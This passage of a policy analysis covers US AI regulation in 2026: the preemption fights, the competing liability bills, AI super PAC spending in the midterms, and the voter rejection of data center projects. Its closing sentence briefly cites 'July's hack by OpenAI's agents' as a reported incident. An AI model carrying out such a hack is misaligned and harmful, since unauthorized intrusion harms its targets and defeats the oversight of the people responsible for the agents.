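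The Obernolte–Trahan draft offered more in return. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would pause state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

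The move from a ten-year ban with no federal rules to a three-year pause with audits may reflect public opinion, but it may equally reflect the need for more Senate votes. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, while an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes, including some from Democrats.

The dispute was still open after the midterms. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could still veto such a standard.

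### Federal liability proposals

Two U.S. Senate bills from 2025 take very different approaches to AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue over harm from defective ones. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would create a safe harbor for developers of tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, provided the developers disclose how their systems work and where they fail.

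Congress does not appear to have settled the matter since. At a Newsweek event a week after the midterms, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, was still calling for federal product-liability rules and an agency to evaluate AI before release. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at the event that existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk.

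Public opinion puts less pressure on lawmakers over liability than the polls suggest. A senator could vote against the AI LEAD Act and still claim to agree with the 72%, on the grounds that people can already sue under state law. Another who supports the RISE Act could point out that it keeps liability for recklessness. Neither senator would be contradicting a poll, because pollsters haven't asked voters to choose between standards of liability. A vote to preempt state laws is much harder to reconcile with the polls.

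Lobbying can matter a great deal in that situation. Companies can support the popular idea that they should be responsible while negotiating over definitions, deadlines and safe harbors, which few voters will ever hear about.

### Money and candidates in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

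The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Despite the larger spending on his side, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted regulation had two candidates to choose from, and Bores's loss was not clearly a defeat for AI rules.

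In South Carolina, AI groups spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The result is weak evidence that AI affected votes, because Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas in the same election. In AP-NORC Center (2026) polling from late September, 73% of adults thought the country was heading in the wrong direction.

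Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Party explains this pattern more simply than AI policy does, since voters choosing on AI policy should have favored candidates backed by Public First over those backed by Leading the Future. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $960,000 helping an Alabama Republican through his primary, for example, and that he lost in November. White also reports that the side supported by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called, but that tally combines two industries, and the largest sum in it, $64 million in Ohio, came from crypto.

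The spending evidently couldn't win seats against the national trend. It may have gained the attention of the winners in safe seats, where Leading the Future spent most of its general-election budget. How those members vote on preemption will be a better measure of the spending's influence than how many of them won.

### The votes on data centers

Voters in 10 states voted directly on data centers in 41 local ballot measures, and the side opposed to development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

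Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while others banned all data centers. A Bowling Green State University poll in October had found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers, so opinion and votes matched in Ohio.

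These measures separate opinion from party better than any candidate's race, because the ballot question had no party label. Persily noted that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike. But the places that held votes are not a random sample, since residents are most likely to force a vote where a project has already made people angry. A yes-or-no question on a ban also leaves out the middle option that drew many people away from a ban in AIPI's survey.

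People probably acted on their opposition to data centers, and not on other opinions about AI, because a data center has an address, neighbors and a date for the zoning hearing. Strength of feeling, at least as surveys measure it, doesn't explain the difference. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May, 48% of Americans strongly opposed an AI data center in their area. In the launch poll, 52% strongly agreed that developers and deployers should be liable. None of the 41 measures covered liability or safety testing, so they can't show that voters would turn out for those issues.

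The issue was less useful to candidates. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving the parties little to disagree about. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to try the message.

*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, had called for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions. Abbott had also grown more skeptical of data centers before election day, as had Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, took both governors' shifts as signs of public pressure but acknowledged that he hadn't seen their private polling.

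### What weak opinion can do

One reading is that broad but weakly held opinion changes little. Most people want AI rules, almost nobody chooses a candidate because of them, and the companies that care most have years to shape the details. The Republicans who opposed data centers but still voted Republican fit this view well, and so does the lack of a federal liability law.

The other reading is that lawmakers also respond to votes they might lose. A member of Congress may know that AI ranks low today and still not want to be attacked in an opponent's ad for protecting AI companies from lawsuits. Abbott and Shapiro changed their positions before anyone had voted. Illinois lawmakers dropped a liability shield after the company that had supported it backed away. AI super PACs changed tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and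 in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AI money in politics clearly ineffective.

Public opinion seems to help more in stopping unpopular bills than in passing popular ones. Opponents of preemption needed only enough nervous lawmakers to refuse to support it. Supporters of a liability law need a majority that agrees on who pays, for which harms and under what standard, and the polls are almost no help with that.

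Salience can also rise quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans politically became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that the salience of AI would rise this way only after a crisis. The crisis might have to hurt people directly, since AI was at the bottom of Cygnal's list in November even after July's hack by OpenAI's agents and September's calls for a slowdown.
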